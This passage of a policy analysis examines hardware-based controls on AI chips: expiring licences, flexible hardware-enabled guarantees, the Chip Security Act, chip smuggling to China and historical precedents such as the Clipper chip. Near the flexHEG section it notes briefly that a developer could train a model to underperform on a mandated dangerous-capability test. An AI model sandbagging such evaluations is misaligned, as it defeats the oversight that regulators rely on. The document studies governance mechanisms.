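Petrie calls this offline licensing because the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The owner can receive licences by email and copy them onto the machine. Because the chip doesn't need to identify what it is working on, Petrie expects the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to recognise one kind of calculation among many. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. In December 2025 Nvidia was still saying that its GPUs had no kill switches.

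The H100 may already have the necessary hardware: signed firmware, rollback protection, and some memory that owners cannot easily alter. But Petrie does not know how much of this memory is free. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, each of which can change just once. If it had 100 and used one for each licence, each licence would have to last about 11 days for the chip to work for three years. Restarts would use up the bits sooner, because a chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off.

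The regulator could avoid this by making licences last longer, but then it would take longer to stop a smuggled chip. Alternatively, the chip could send a new request for approval each time it starts, and again whenever its allowance runs out. This needs no permanent record of old licences, but a data centre could not keep a supply of licences for emergencies.

The regulator would sign licences with one private key, and the manufacturer would use another to sign the firmware, which contains the public key for checking the regulator's signature. The manufacturer could therefore put another regulator in charge, or remove the licence check, by signing new firmware. A thief with either private key could also free chips from control. To reduce the risk, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group. He would not let manufacturers decide who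 gets a licence, because they might fear bad publicity if they refused a customer.

If a manufacturer signed firmware with a broken licence check by mistake, the damage could be as great as from a stolen key. Owners could keep using that firmware by avoiding later updates, and refusing them new licences would not help because their chips would no longer need any. Petrie recommends thorough testing, and rewards for researchers who find flaws and report them privately.

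He also accepts that physical attacks could defeat a version without new hardware, but thinks they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The cheap 2025 attacks on server memory are a reason for caution about this view, though they targeted a different part of the machine.

Licences would give a regulator much more power than location checks would. The regulator could stop renewing licences for chips that an inspector could not find, and Petrie also wants it to be able to delay renewals for everyone if an AI system proved very dangerous. An honest owner would depend on the regulator's goodwill and working computers to stay in business. The owner could protect itself by storing several licences in advance, but a large enough store would also let it ignore an emergency stop. Petrie suggests issuing new licences only after the chip has proved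 that it used the old ones.

Imposing licences on chips that customers already own would be hard. Petrie suggests that if governments can't compel owners to install an update, installing it could be a condition of keeping the warranty or of getting easy approval for future purchases. New chips could leave the factory with the licence check installed. He thinks manufacturers might accept the check if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

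### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let the rules on an AI chip change after it is sold. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the idea for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Their design would seal the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could observe everything going in and out, sign statements about it, and stop the AI chip from breaking a rule.

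If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its private keys. It could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses. The designers would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Suppose two countries agree not to train any AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level above which a 2023 US order required developers to report their models. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, would reach the limit in about 58 days:

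10<sup>26</sup> / (50,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 5 million seconds

One chip's count would not show that the cluster was near the limit, so the guarantee processors would each count the operations on their own chips, combine the totals over encrypted connections, and report only whether the model had stayed below the limit. The other country would not learn the exact number of operations or how the model worked.

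Other rules could stop a chip from working outside a region or allow a model to run only on approved devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a strong flexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could rely on the chip to obey its rules wherever it was.

Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules. The owner could set them, and might use the guarantee processor only to prove claims about her own work. A group of states could also set them, with a minimum number required to approve each change. The processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed it.

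A quorum would divide power more effectively than the Clipper chip's two escrow agencies, which belonged to the same government. But guarantee processors might require a firmware update every three months or so, and block the AI chip if the update did not arrive. Any state whose signature the update needed could then shut down chips everywhere by refusing to sign, even if no rule mentioned licences. Rival states would also have to trust the hardware, so Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the factories to be monitored well enough to satisfy every party.

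The strength a chip's enclosure needs depends on the promise it protects. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain that evidence of tampering is enough to verify what chips have done, provided nobody can tamper with many of them unnoticed. A promise about the future requires a stronger enclosure, because a state that abandons an agreement may not care who notices. The enclosure then has to disable the chip before the state can get past it.

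Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their estimates make that unlikely for the most secure version, which manufacturers would build into new AI chips. They estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers had started when the report came out in April 2025, the transition would end between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

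Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider adding parts to existing machines. The network card is a promising candidate because a chip's data already passes through it on the way to other machines. However, an attacker may find it easier to separate an added part from the AI chip. Software would be faster still. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using protected areas of processors to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model, but this depends on the limited physical security of today's hardware.

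Buyers would have to accept some cost and risk. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a 1% to 2% increase in the cost of a data centre would be tolerable in normal circumstances, and 5% if regulations required it. They also want false alarms to be rare, because an enclosure that registered a fault as an attack could destroy a working chip. Sealed chips could also be harder to repair.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the idea is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Some of the rules they have in mind also raise problems that better hardware would not solve. For example, states might require every large model to take an automatic test for dangerous abilities during training, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. The guarantee processor might be able to check for such training, but Petrie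 and colleagues think this would be very difficult without revealing how the developer builds its models.

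## The Chip Security Act and the reactions of Nvidia and China

Nvidia has begun to require location checks from some of its foreign customers. The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, but by 4 December they had not released the final text. The first version required verifying where chips are, while the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also allows inspections and companies' own certifications.

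### Evidence of smuggling

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasted this with reports that sellers at a market in Shenzhen openly offered H100s, and that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months through Southeast Asian ports. Huang has since changed his position, telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

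Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer how smugglers usually get chips into China. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment can be a handful of GPUs or as many as 10,000.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety's political arm, CAIS Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. That number of chips is also the middle estimate in a 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Later estimates are higher partly because they include 2025. One of them, from Epoch AI, also measures smuggled chips in H100 equivalents instead of counting them individually.

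Court cases show how individual smuggling schemes worked, though they can't establish the total amount smuggled. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The prosecutors said members of the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over servers that may have gone on to China.

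Huang told the senators he thought the chips were diverted after Nvidia had sold them to computer manufacturers. According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not sending them to China. If he is right, the argument for a check on the chip itself is stronger, because Nvidia has no contract with the later buyers.

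Senators also complained about the remote use of chips, which no location check can detect. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

### From location checks to a choice of mechanisms

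The bill covers advanced AI chips subject to export controls, and computers that contain them. Chips that stay in the United States are exempt.

The 2025 bill required location verification but left the technique open. The committee's text instead requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Rehman counts about four acceptable kinds, including a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's approved site, a certification by an American company or its subsidiary that it keeps the chips under secure control, and a location check based on how long a chip takes to reply. The Commerce Department chooses which kind to require.

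| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that can reveal diversion, such as audits, certifications or location checks |
| Deadline for this requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
| If the study finds suitable ones | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two years of the study |
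| Deadline for rules on reporting | 180 days | One year |
| What companies must report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism |

The wider choice makes the bill easier to obey, but the bill might not lead to any new check on the chip, because Commerce could satisfy its basic duty with visits and paperwork. The requirement also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and only with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, so nobody could use it to demand the sealed enclosures that researchers hope to build in a few years.

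Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. She says she has no legal training, but the wording she quotes does allow this. Commerce could prevent it by requiring surprise visits in its rules.

If the bill became law in December 2026, the first checks would have to be in place by December 2027. The study of stronger mechanisms would be due in December 2028, and Commerce could then take until December 2030 to require them. By that time, many chips exported in 2027 would be near the end of their working lives. Commerce could act before these deadlines.

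The original 180 days might have been enough to add a location check in software, which Transformer reports could take as little as six months by one estimate. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Rehman assumes that pressure from industry, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, led to the extra time.

The committee's text makes the reporting duty stricter in one way. The first bill required a company to report a chip if it received credible information that something was wrong. The new text also requires a report if the check fails to confirm that nothing is wrong. Suppose a GPU in Malaysia replies too slowly to rule out that it is in China. The owner may have done nothing wrong, but if the problem continues after a reasonable time for repairs, the company must report it to Commerce. An owner therefore could not avoid attention simply by disconnecting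 the chip. The rule would probably also produce more false alarms, which Commerce would need staff to investigate.

The committee's text also lets Commerce keep a register of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman thinks the register should be compulsory because it could later help governments verify compliance with a treaty on AI.

### The clause on kill switches

According to a clause quoted by CAIS Action Fund, the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofenced chip would stop working outside a permitted area. The clause also seems to mean that the bill could not require the expiring licences that Petrie proposed, since a chip would not compute without a valid licence.

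The group says that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", which overstates the protection. The quoted clause limits what the government can demand under this law. It does not stop Nvidia from building a kill switch voluntarily, or Congress from requiring one in a later law. This distinction may matter more to a foreign government that plans to use the chips for ten years than to an American customer.

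### The defence bill

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, so members often try to attach other measures to it. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

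Supporters want to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to other legislation. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. It would also address remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines used to make advanced chips.

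House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that Congress was moving towards a consensus on limiting chip exports to China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) linked this shift to allegations about Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Scott, whose support was the last that the negotiators needed, gave it on 3 December. He had not signalled support before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

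Faisal reported the next day that leaders in both chambers had agreed to include all three bills and expected to release the full text within days. The final act was therefore likely to contain some form of the Chip Security Act, but both chambers still had to vote on the text and the president had to sign it. Faisal summarises the bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiators kept the choice of mechanisms. The deadlines could still differ from those the committee approved.

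Congress can also drop a measure late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a different export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. In November, the former Republican congressman Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should leave out the chip provisions this time too, because they would harm the American chip industry. President Trump may be less able to resist such measures than he was in 2025. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that he might have no choice but to bargain.

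### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors include Cotton, the Republican representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, and the Democrat Bill Foster. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports the bill and told the December hearing that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

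The supporters' best argument is that verification could allow more exports. Without it, the United States can either refuse to sell to countries where smuggling is common, which also denies chips to honest buyers there, or sell and accept that some chips will go to China. CAIS Action Fund argues that a reliable check would let American companies sell to Malaysia, for example, with less fear of accidentally supplying Chinese companies. The benefit depends on Commerce relaxing other restrictions once the checks work, which the bill does not require.

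Industry groups have been the main opponents. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider what they called burdensome tracking requirements, and to have the technology reviewed and standardised first. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade groups also pointed out that many data centres are deliberately not connected to the internet, so their chips could not answer a distant server.

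The committee's text largely addresses the last objection, because an isolated data centre could use audits or certifications. It also weakens the claim that the Act is infeasible, because the law would require only techniques that already work.

The argument about testing is harder to settle. The associations wanted someone to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before Congress required it. CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test something worldwide while its opponents prevent anyone from using it. But the published tests have been small, and a check that works on one H100 may produce an unmanageable number of false alarms across a million chips. A law that started with a few high-risk countries could have addressed both sides' concerns. Nvidia's programme may now supply much of the missing evidence, because it requires cloud companies in many countries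 to use the tool.

Trade groups also worry about sales. The Information Technology Industry Council said tracking could make American chip companies less competitive, and another association raised similar concerns. CAIS Action Fund suspects a different motive, and quotes David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Both claims are plausible and compatible, since a chip maker could lose both honest customers who dislike tracking and the indirect income from smuggled chips.

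### Nvidia's appeal to the Clipper chip

On 5 August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement saying that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and never should. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act at the time, and China had just accused Nvidia of selling chips with backdoors. Reber argued that hackers could also use any secret way into a chip, and Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes his conclusion that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

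Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which he said showed everything wrong with built-in backdoors. He wrote that researchers found serious flaws in it, that the escrow system created a central weakness adversaries could exploit, and that the government's access destroyed users' confidence.

Most of this is fair, and Blaze also worried about stored keys. But Reber implied that the flaws researchers discovered endangered users, whereas the one Blaze found let users shut the government out. It showed how owners can escape controls, which should worry an exporter more than a customer. Reber also did not discuss the commercial reasons for Clipper's failure, although the fear of losing foreign sales is the part of Clipper's history that most resembles Nvidia's position.

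The Clipper comparison fits a kill switch better than a location check. CAIS Action Fund points out that a location check does not reveal the data or AI models on a chip. It could also come in a software update, whereas Clipper needed a new chip. The group is less convincing when it contrasts the new bill's openness with a "secret government program". Clipper's purpose was public, although its cipher was secret, and people rejected the chip largely because they understood that purpose.

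Transformer noted at the time that the 2025 bill did not require a kill switch either. Reber was arguing against a stronger measure than the one before Congress, though researchers had proposed such measures and Chinese officials had noticed them.

In the same statement, Reber accepted monitoring software if customers knew about it and agreed to it. He wrote that optional features under the user's control, such as a lost-phone finder, were not backdoors. CAIS Action Fund quotes this to defend the bill, because the owner of a chip could control the software for a location check. But a phone's owner can turn off the finder without consequences, while a company that turned off a compulsory check would have to explain itself to the US government.

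Nvidia has since decided to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, which brings it closer to the bill than to Reber's standard. The software can only report on a GPU, so Nvidia has kept its promise about kill switches.

### What Nvidia told Foster

Foster, a physicist who has designed computer chips, worked on the bill's technical questions with Nvidia's representatives. On 12 November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that the representatives had said Nvidia could implement the bill's measures. They never put this in writing, but he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

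Foster, a sponsor of the bill, was describing private conversations that nobody else has confirmed. But his account fits what Nvidia has said and done elsewhere. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling location verification software "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia had built such software by the end of 2025. Foster's account goes further only because it concerns the measures in the bill.

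Foster and the Semiconductor Industry Association may both have been right, because the association also speaks for companies with different chips and smaller budgets than Nvidia's. But it is hard to see how Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, could now use infeasibility as its main objection.

Huang did not make that objection in December. He told the senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that not every customer or country would necessarily accept it. Nvidia's remaining doubts therefore seem to be about whether buyers will agree to use it.

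### China's backdoor allegation

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for supporting documents but published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

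Chinese authorities then put pressure on buyers. In August Bloomberg reported that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government and security work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips.

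China was also expanding its own supply of AI chips. Transformer mentioned reports of a plan to triple production in 2026, and the growing success of Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer.

Beijing objected again in July 2026, when American lawmakers moved to put the three bills into the defence act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move as a new escalation in the rivalry between the two countries. China was responding to the whole package, which included a ban on the best chips and limits on chipmaking machines, so its protest is weak evidence of how much it minds location checks.

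### Tracking, export controls and industrial policy

The Chip Security Act is unlikely to be the reason Nvidia lost its Chinese market, because China's efforts to build its own chips and the American limits on sales both began before the bill. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, and the American export controls of 2022 gave it a much stronger reason to build its own AI chips. In April 2025, a month before Cotton introduced the bill, the United States began to require a licence for the H20, so Chinese companies had already seen it cut off their supply without using any technology in the chip. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

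That July, the US government said it would allow H20 sales again. About two weeks later, the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia and cited the tracking proposals, though it is unclear whether they were its real reason. The United States would learn little from checking the location of an H20 that an approved customer was using legally in China. A remote shutdown would be a serious threat, but the bill did not require one.

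The rule for state-funded data centres is clearer evidence of industrial policy. It applied to foreign AI chips in general, whether or not anyone had proposed to track them, and it guaranteed Chinese manufacturers a market. Security may also have been part of the motive, because the United States had repeatedly stopped and resumed exports, which gave China a reason to look for other suppliers even if it had found no backdoor.

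Chinese buyers were less hostile than their government, and the proposals did not remove their demand for Nvidia's best chips. The smuggling estimates suggest that many were willing to take legal risks to get these chips while Congress was discussing how to track them. Perhaps the buyers didn't expect the checks to apply to chips they already had, or thought they could avoid the checks.

American policy has kept changing. In January 2026 the administration replaced its presumption against H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. Trump had already announced that the government would take a 25% fee, as Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Faisal, though it still earned $2.4 billion in the latest quarter from less advanced chips in China. Any effect of the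 tracking proposals on these sales is hard to separate from the effects of the licences, the fee and China's own guidance.

The effect of tracking should be easier to see in countries that the United States still wants to supply. Transformer describes the fear that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese companies such as Huawei, which in 2025 remained far behind in quality and volume. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf may therefore object to the checks but accept them while no other supplier can offer comparable chips. Nvidia's new requirement will test this before the law does, because it applies to companies in those regions and not only to customers under suspicion.

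## Where the cases agree and how AI chips differ

Eleven earlier attempts to build rules into hardware compare as follows.

| Case | Who required the hardware | What its owner gained | Who held the keys | How circumvention went | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | No law, but US agencies bought it | Encrypted telephone calls | Two US government agencies | A weak check let users shut the government out, but buying another product was easier | Few sales, defunct by 1996 |
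| TPM | The US Defense Department, then Microsoft | Disk encryption | The modules' makers, and Microsoft for its online checks | Several flaws, mostly hard to exploit on a large scale | In almost every new Windows PC |
| DVD players | The DVD licence | Films on disc | An association of film, electronics and computer companies | A free program copied discs from 1999 | Profitable format, widespread copying |
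| Blu-ray and HDCP | Private licences | High-definition films | AACS LA for discs, Intel for HDCP | Attackers found new disc keys, and HDCP's master key became public | Both still in use |
| Xbox One | Microsoft's own choice | Possibly a cheaper console | Microsoft | No piracy for over twelve years | Protection outlasted production |
| Digital audio recorders | A 1992 statute | Freedom from lawsuits over home copying | Nobody (the system used copy codes) | People copied music on computers, which the law exempted | Law in force, recorders rare |
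| Analogue video recorders | A 1998 statute | Almost nothing | Nobody (the system used a signal on the tape) | Digital recorders fell outside the law | Recorders obsolete |
| Hollings bill | A 2002 bill | Supposedly more films online | Undecided | None | Died without a vote |
| Broadcast flag | The FCC | Supposedly better free television | Nobody, for the flag itself | None | A court struck it down in 2005 |
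| SGX on PCs | Intel's own choice, and the licence for 4K discs | 4K films on a PC | Intel | Researchers extracted keys | Intel dropped it from new PCs |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Nvidia's own choice | A better chance of finding a card, if it worked | Nvidia | Mining software restored full speed within 15 months | Nvidia removed it in 2022 |

### Why some hardware spread

Hardware seems to spread when it does something for its owner. The TPM, for example, protects the data on lost laptops, and almost every new PC has one. The best counterexample is DVD copy protection, which did nothing for people who bought players, yet more than 300 companies signed the licence. Buyers wanted films, and the studios would not sell them on disc without copy protection.

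A better rule is that people accept such hardware when it comes with something they want and can't easily get without it. Clipper fails this test because AT&T also sold similar boxes without escrow. SGX let people play 4K discs on PCs, but probably too few did to keep Intel interested. The rule can become circular, since after any success one can say that buyers must have wanted what they got. It helps only if one asks in advance what buyers could get without the hardware.

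*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that argues for building rules into AI chips, proposes that the Commerce Department promise chip makers access to export markets if they install certain security features. The department might, for instance, relax its policy of refusing sales to lower-risk customers in China.

The Clinton administration made companies a similar offer over key recovery in 1996 and dropped it two years later. The offer rewarded the companies but gave their foreign customers no reason to want key recovery. Under CNAS's bargain, a buyer in Malaysia would at least get a chip that the United States might otherwise refuse to sell there. This benefit would disappear if another supplier offered a comparable chip.

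### How owners got around the rules

The Xbox One's protection held until long after Microsoft had stopped making the console. So even if owners eventually defeat every protection, as the table could suggest, it matters more when a protection fails, what the attack costs and how many other people can use it. The PlayStation 5 was defeated faster, which is a reason not to expect every console to do as well as the Xbox One.

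CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites another success, the Secure Enclave, a security component that keeps unapproved software off iPhones and MacBooks. Rohlf (2024), a critic of hardware controls on AI chips, agrees that the component has largely held up. But he expects people evading export controls to invest far more than people trying to unlock a phone. Most iPhone owners also have little reason to attack the component, because they are glad it deters thieves.

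In several cases people got around the control without defeating the hardware, so a stronger chip would not have stopped them. They bought telephones without Clipper, copied music on computers, or used a driver that Nvidia had released by mistake. The nearest equivalent for AI chips is renting them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a Washington think tank's critique of the Chip Security Act, points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

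### Whom people trusted with the keys

Letting companies hold the keys has been acceptable to many users but not to many governments. The public rejected Clipper's government escrow agencies, yet many Windows users let Microsoft store their recovery keys, even though the FBI can get those keys with a warrant. The proposals that followed Clipper would have given the keys to private companies, and most foreign governments still refused to take part. Private companies also held the TPM's keys, and that did not satisfy China or, for its most sensitive computers, Germany.

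A foreign government may see little difference between an American company and the US government, because the US government can give the company orders. People seem to care less about whether a key holder is public or private than about who can command it and what they could lose if it turned against them. A country whose data centres depend on American approval has much more to lose than a home user who distrusts Microsoft and might lose some privacy.

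CSIS finds a similar worry among American allies. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have recently reconsidered or backed away from buying the F-35 fighter, partly because its software might give the United States some control over it. They also worried about rising costs and wanted more independence in general, so it is hard to tell how much the software mattered.

CSIS also compares the Chip Security Act with Clipper. By CSIS's account, European and Asian companies sold alternatives to Clipper by appealing to privacy and sovereignty, and American companies lost business and reputation. The evidence for such losses is thin, though there is better evidence that companies feared losing foreign customers. Foreign encryption products were already common in 1993, American export limits helped them whether or not Clipper existed, and the industry's figures for lost sales were forecasts.

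Petrie and colleagues would answer such distrust by making their entire hardware design open to inspection. This would help, but a government would also have to know that the factory had built the chip to that design. O'Gara and colleagues note that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find the security features and for defenders to find anything hidden inside.

### Who could stop a mandate

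No mandate in the table succeeded when the companies that would have had to build the hardware united against it. The main industries agreed to the two statutes that took effect, while technology companies strongly resisted Clipper and the Hollings bill. Even cooperation from manufacturers may not be enough, since librarians and consumer groups got the broadcast flag overturned in court.

AI chip makers fear losing business, as software companies did in the 1990s. CSIS judges that they worry less about the technical burden of the Chip Security Act than about losing customers in countries that value their independence. It described Nvidia, AMD and Intel as publicly cautious, neither openly opposing nor endorsing the bill. Nvidia has since moved closer to the bill's approach by requiring some foreign customers to use its own monitoring software.

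A control can also end because its sponsor loses interest, as when Intel dropped SGX from PCs and Nvidia removed its mining limiter. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that the government might change its mind. Congress has since moved towards tighter restrictions, but chips sold now may still be in use when the policy changes.

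### What is different about AI chips

The IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that only a handful of companies design and manufacture the most advanced AI chips. CNAS adds that their supply chain lies within a small number of allied countries, so few governments would have to agree on a requirement. With DVDs, by contrast, a mistake by any of hundreds of licensees could expose a key. But O'Gara and colleagues point to chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, so the concentration may not last. The United States could regulate these companies too, but not Chinese chip makers.

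AI chips are also far more expensive than earlier security hardware. CAIS Action Fund's estimate of chips smuggled to China in 2024 implies a price of about $36,000 to $50,000 each. A security feature would add little to that price. On CSIS's figures, the servers for location checks would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year if they served a million chips. Clipper was at a greater disadvantage because it competed with software that cost almost nothing to copy.

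However, removing the controls from an expensive chip is also worth more effort. Microsoft wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost $600, an amount that would hardly matter to someone who has bought a $40,000 chip.

Most earlier devices were in homes, where nobody could inspect them. AI chips usually sit by the thousand in data centres, which inspectors can visit if the owner or government lets them in. CNAS thinks that chips that reveal tampering but don't prevent it might be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible. Checking chips remotely is harder. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may just be switched off.

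Updates could give the maker some power over the owner, but miners could ignore the driver that restored Nvidia's limit. CNAS wants to prevent this with a security module that would stop an AI chip from running without current firmware. Today's chips, however, can keep calculating without the maker's help. Buyers pay billions of dollars for smuggled chips even though they presumably can't count on support from Nvidia.

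An AI chip is also harder to protect physically than a bank card. O'Gara and colleagues explain that much of the research on tamper resistance concerns small chips that use little power, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. A sealed enclosure has to let heat out and very fast data connections in without giving an attacker an opening. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and wrote that the protected areas on AI chips had received little independent testing. The TEE.fail attack suggests that their caution was justified.

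Controls on AI chips would also likely face stronger adversaries. Rohlf warns that a state could buy many chips to experiment on, try to steal the source code, and break into the computers of the engineers who wrote it. Few of the pirates and miners in the earlier cases could have done all this. Rohlf concludes that the protection would have to be nearly perfect to be useful for long.

CNAS agrees that today's commercial features can't be relied on against a well-funded attacker who has the chip. It estimated in January 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough. But it recommends starting sooner, with simple firmware licences for chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling, and adding stronger protection later. It also suggests a public prize for finding flaws in existing chips. CNAS's approach seems reasonable against smugglers who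 fear discovery, but Rohlf's standard is more appropriate against a state that doesn't care about being discovered.

Buyers could avoid even perfect controls by choosing a chip without them. Rohlf argues that the controls offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them, because an adversary will take the easiest route to computing power. That claim is too strong while other chips are scarce. According to older figures from CAIS Action Fund, Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 alone was 1.8 million. Triple that output would have met only a third of the demand.

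Still, a shortage of chips does not prevent progress. CSIS says that the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models with a mix of chips bought before the restrictions, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American export controls alone won't keep China from developing more advanced AI. The controls may still be useful for slowing China down.

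### Copied films and freed chips

A few failures undermine controls on AI chips less than they undermine copy protection. As Biddle and colleagues explained, one unprotected copy of a film can serve everyone who wants it. Film protection that failed on 1% of players would therefore be almost worthless. An AI chip freed from its controls adds only its own computing power. If owners free 1% of 100,000 chips, they gain the use of 1,000 chips, and the controls still work on the other 99,000.

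How many chips owners free depends on how the cost grows. For any method:

cost per chip = shared cost / number of chips + cost of work on each chip

Suppose, for illustration, that finding a flaw costs $5 million and using it on each chip costs almost nothing. Bypassing the controls on 10,000 chips would then cost about $500 per chip. If there were no such flaw and owners had to physically alter each chip for $5,000, bypassing the controls on 10,000 chips would cost $50 million, ten times as much. The two methods cost the same at 1,000 chips. Above that number, the reusable flaw is cheaper, and its cost per chip keeps falling, to about $50 at 100,000 chips.

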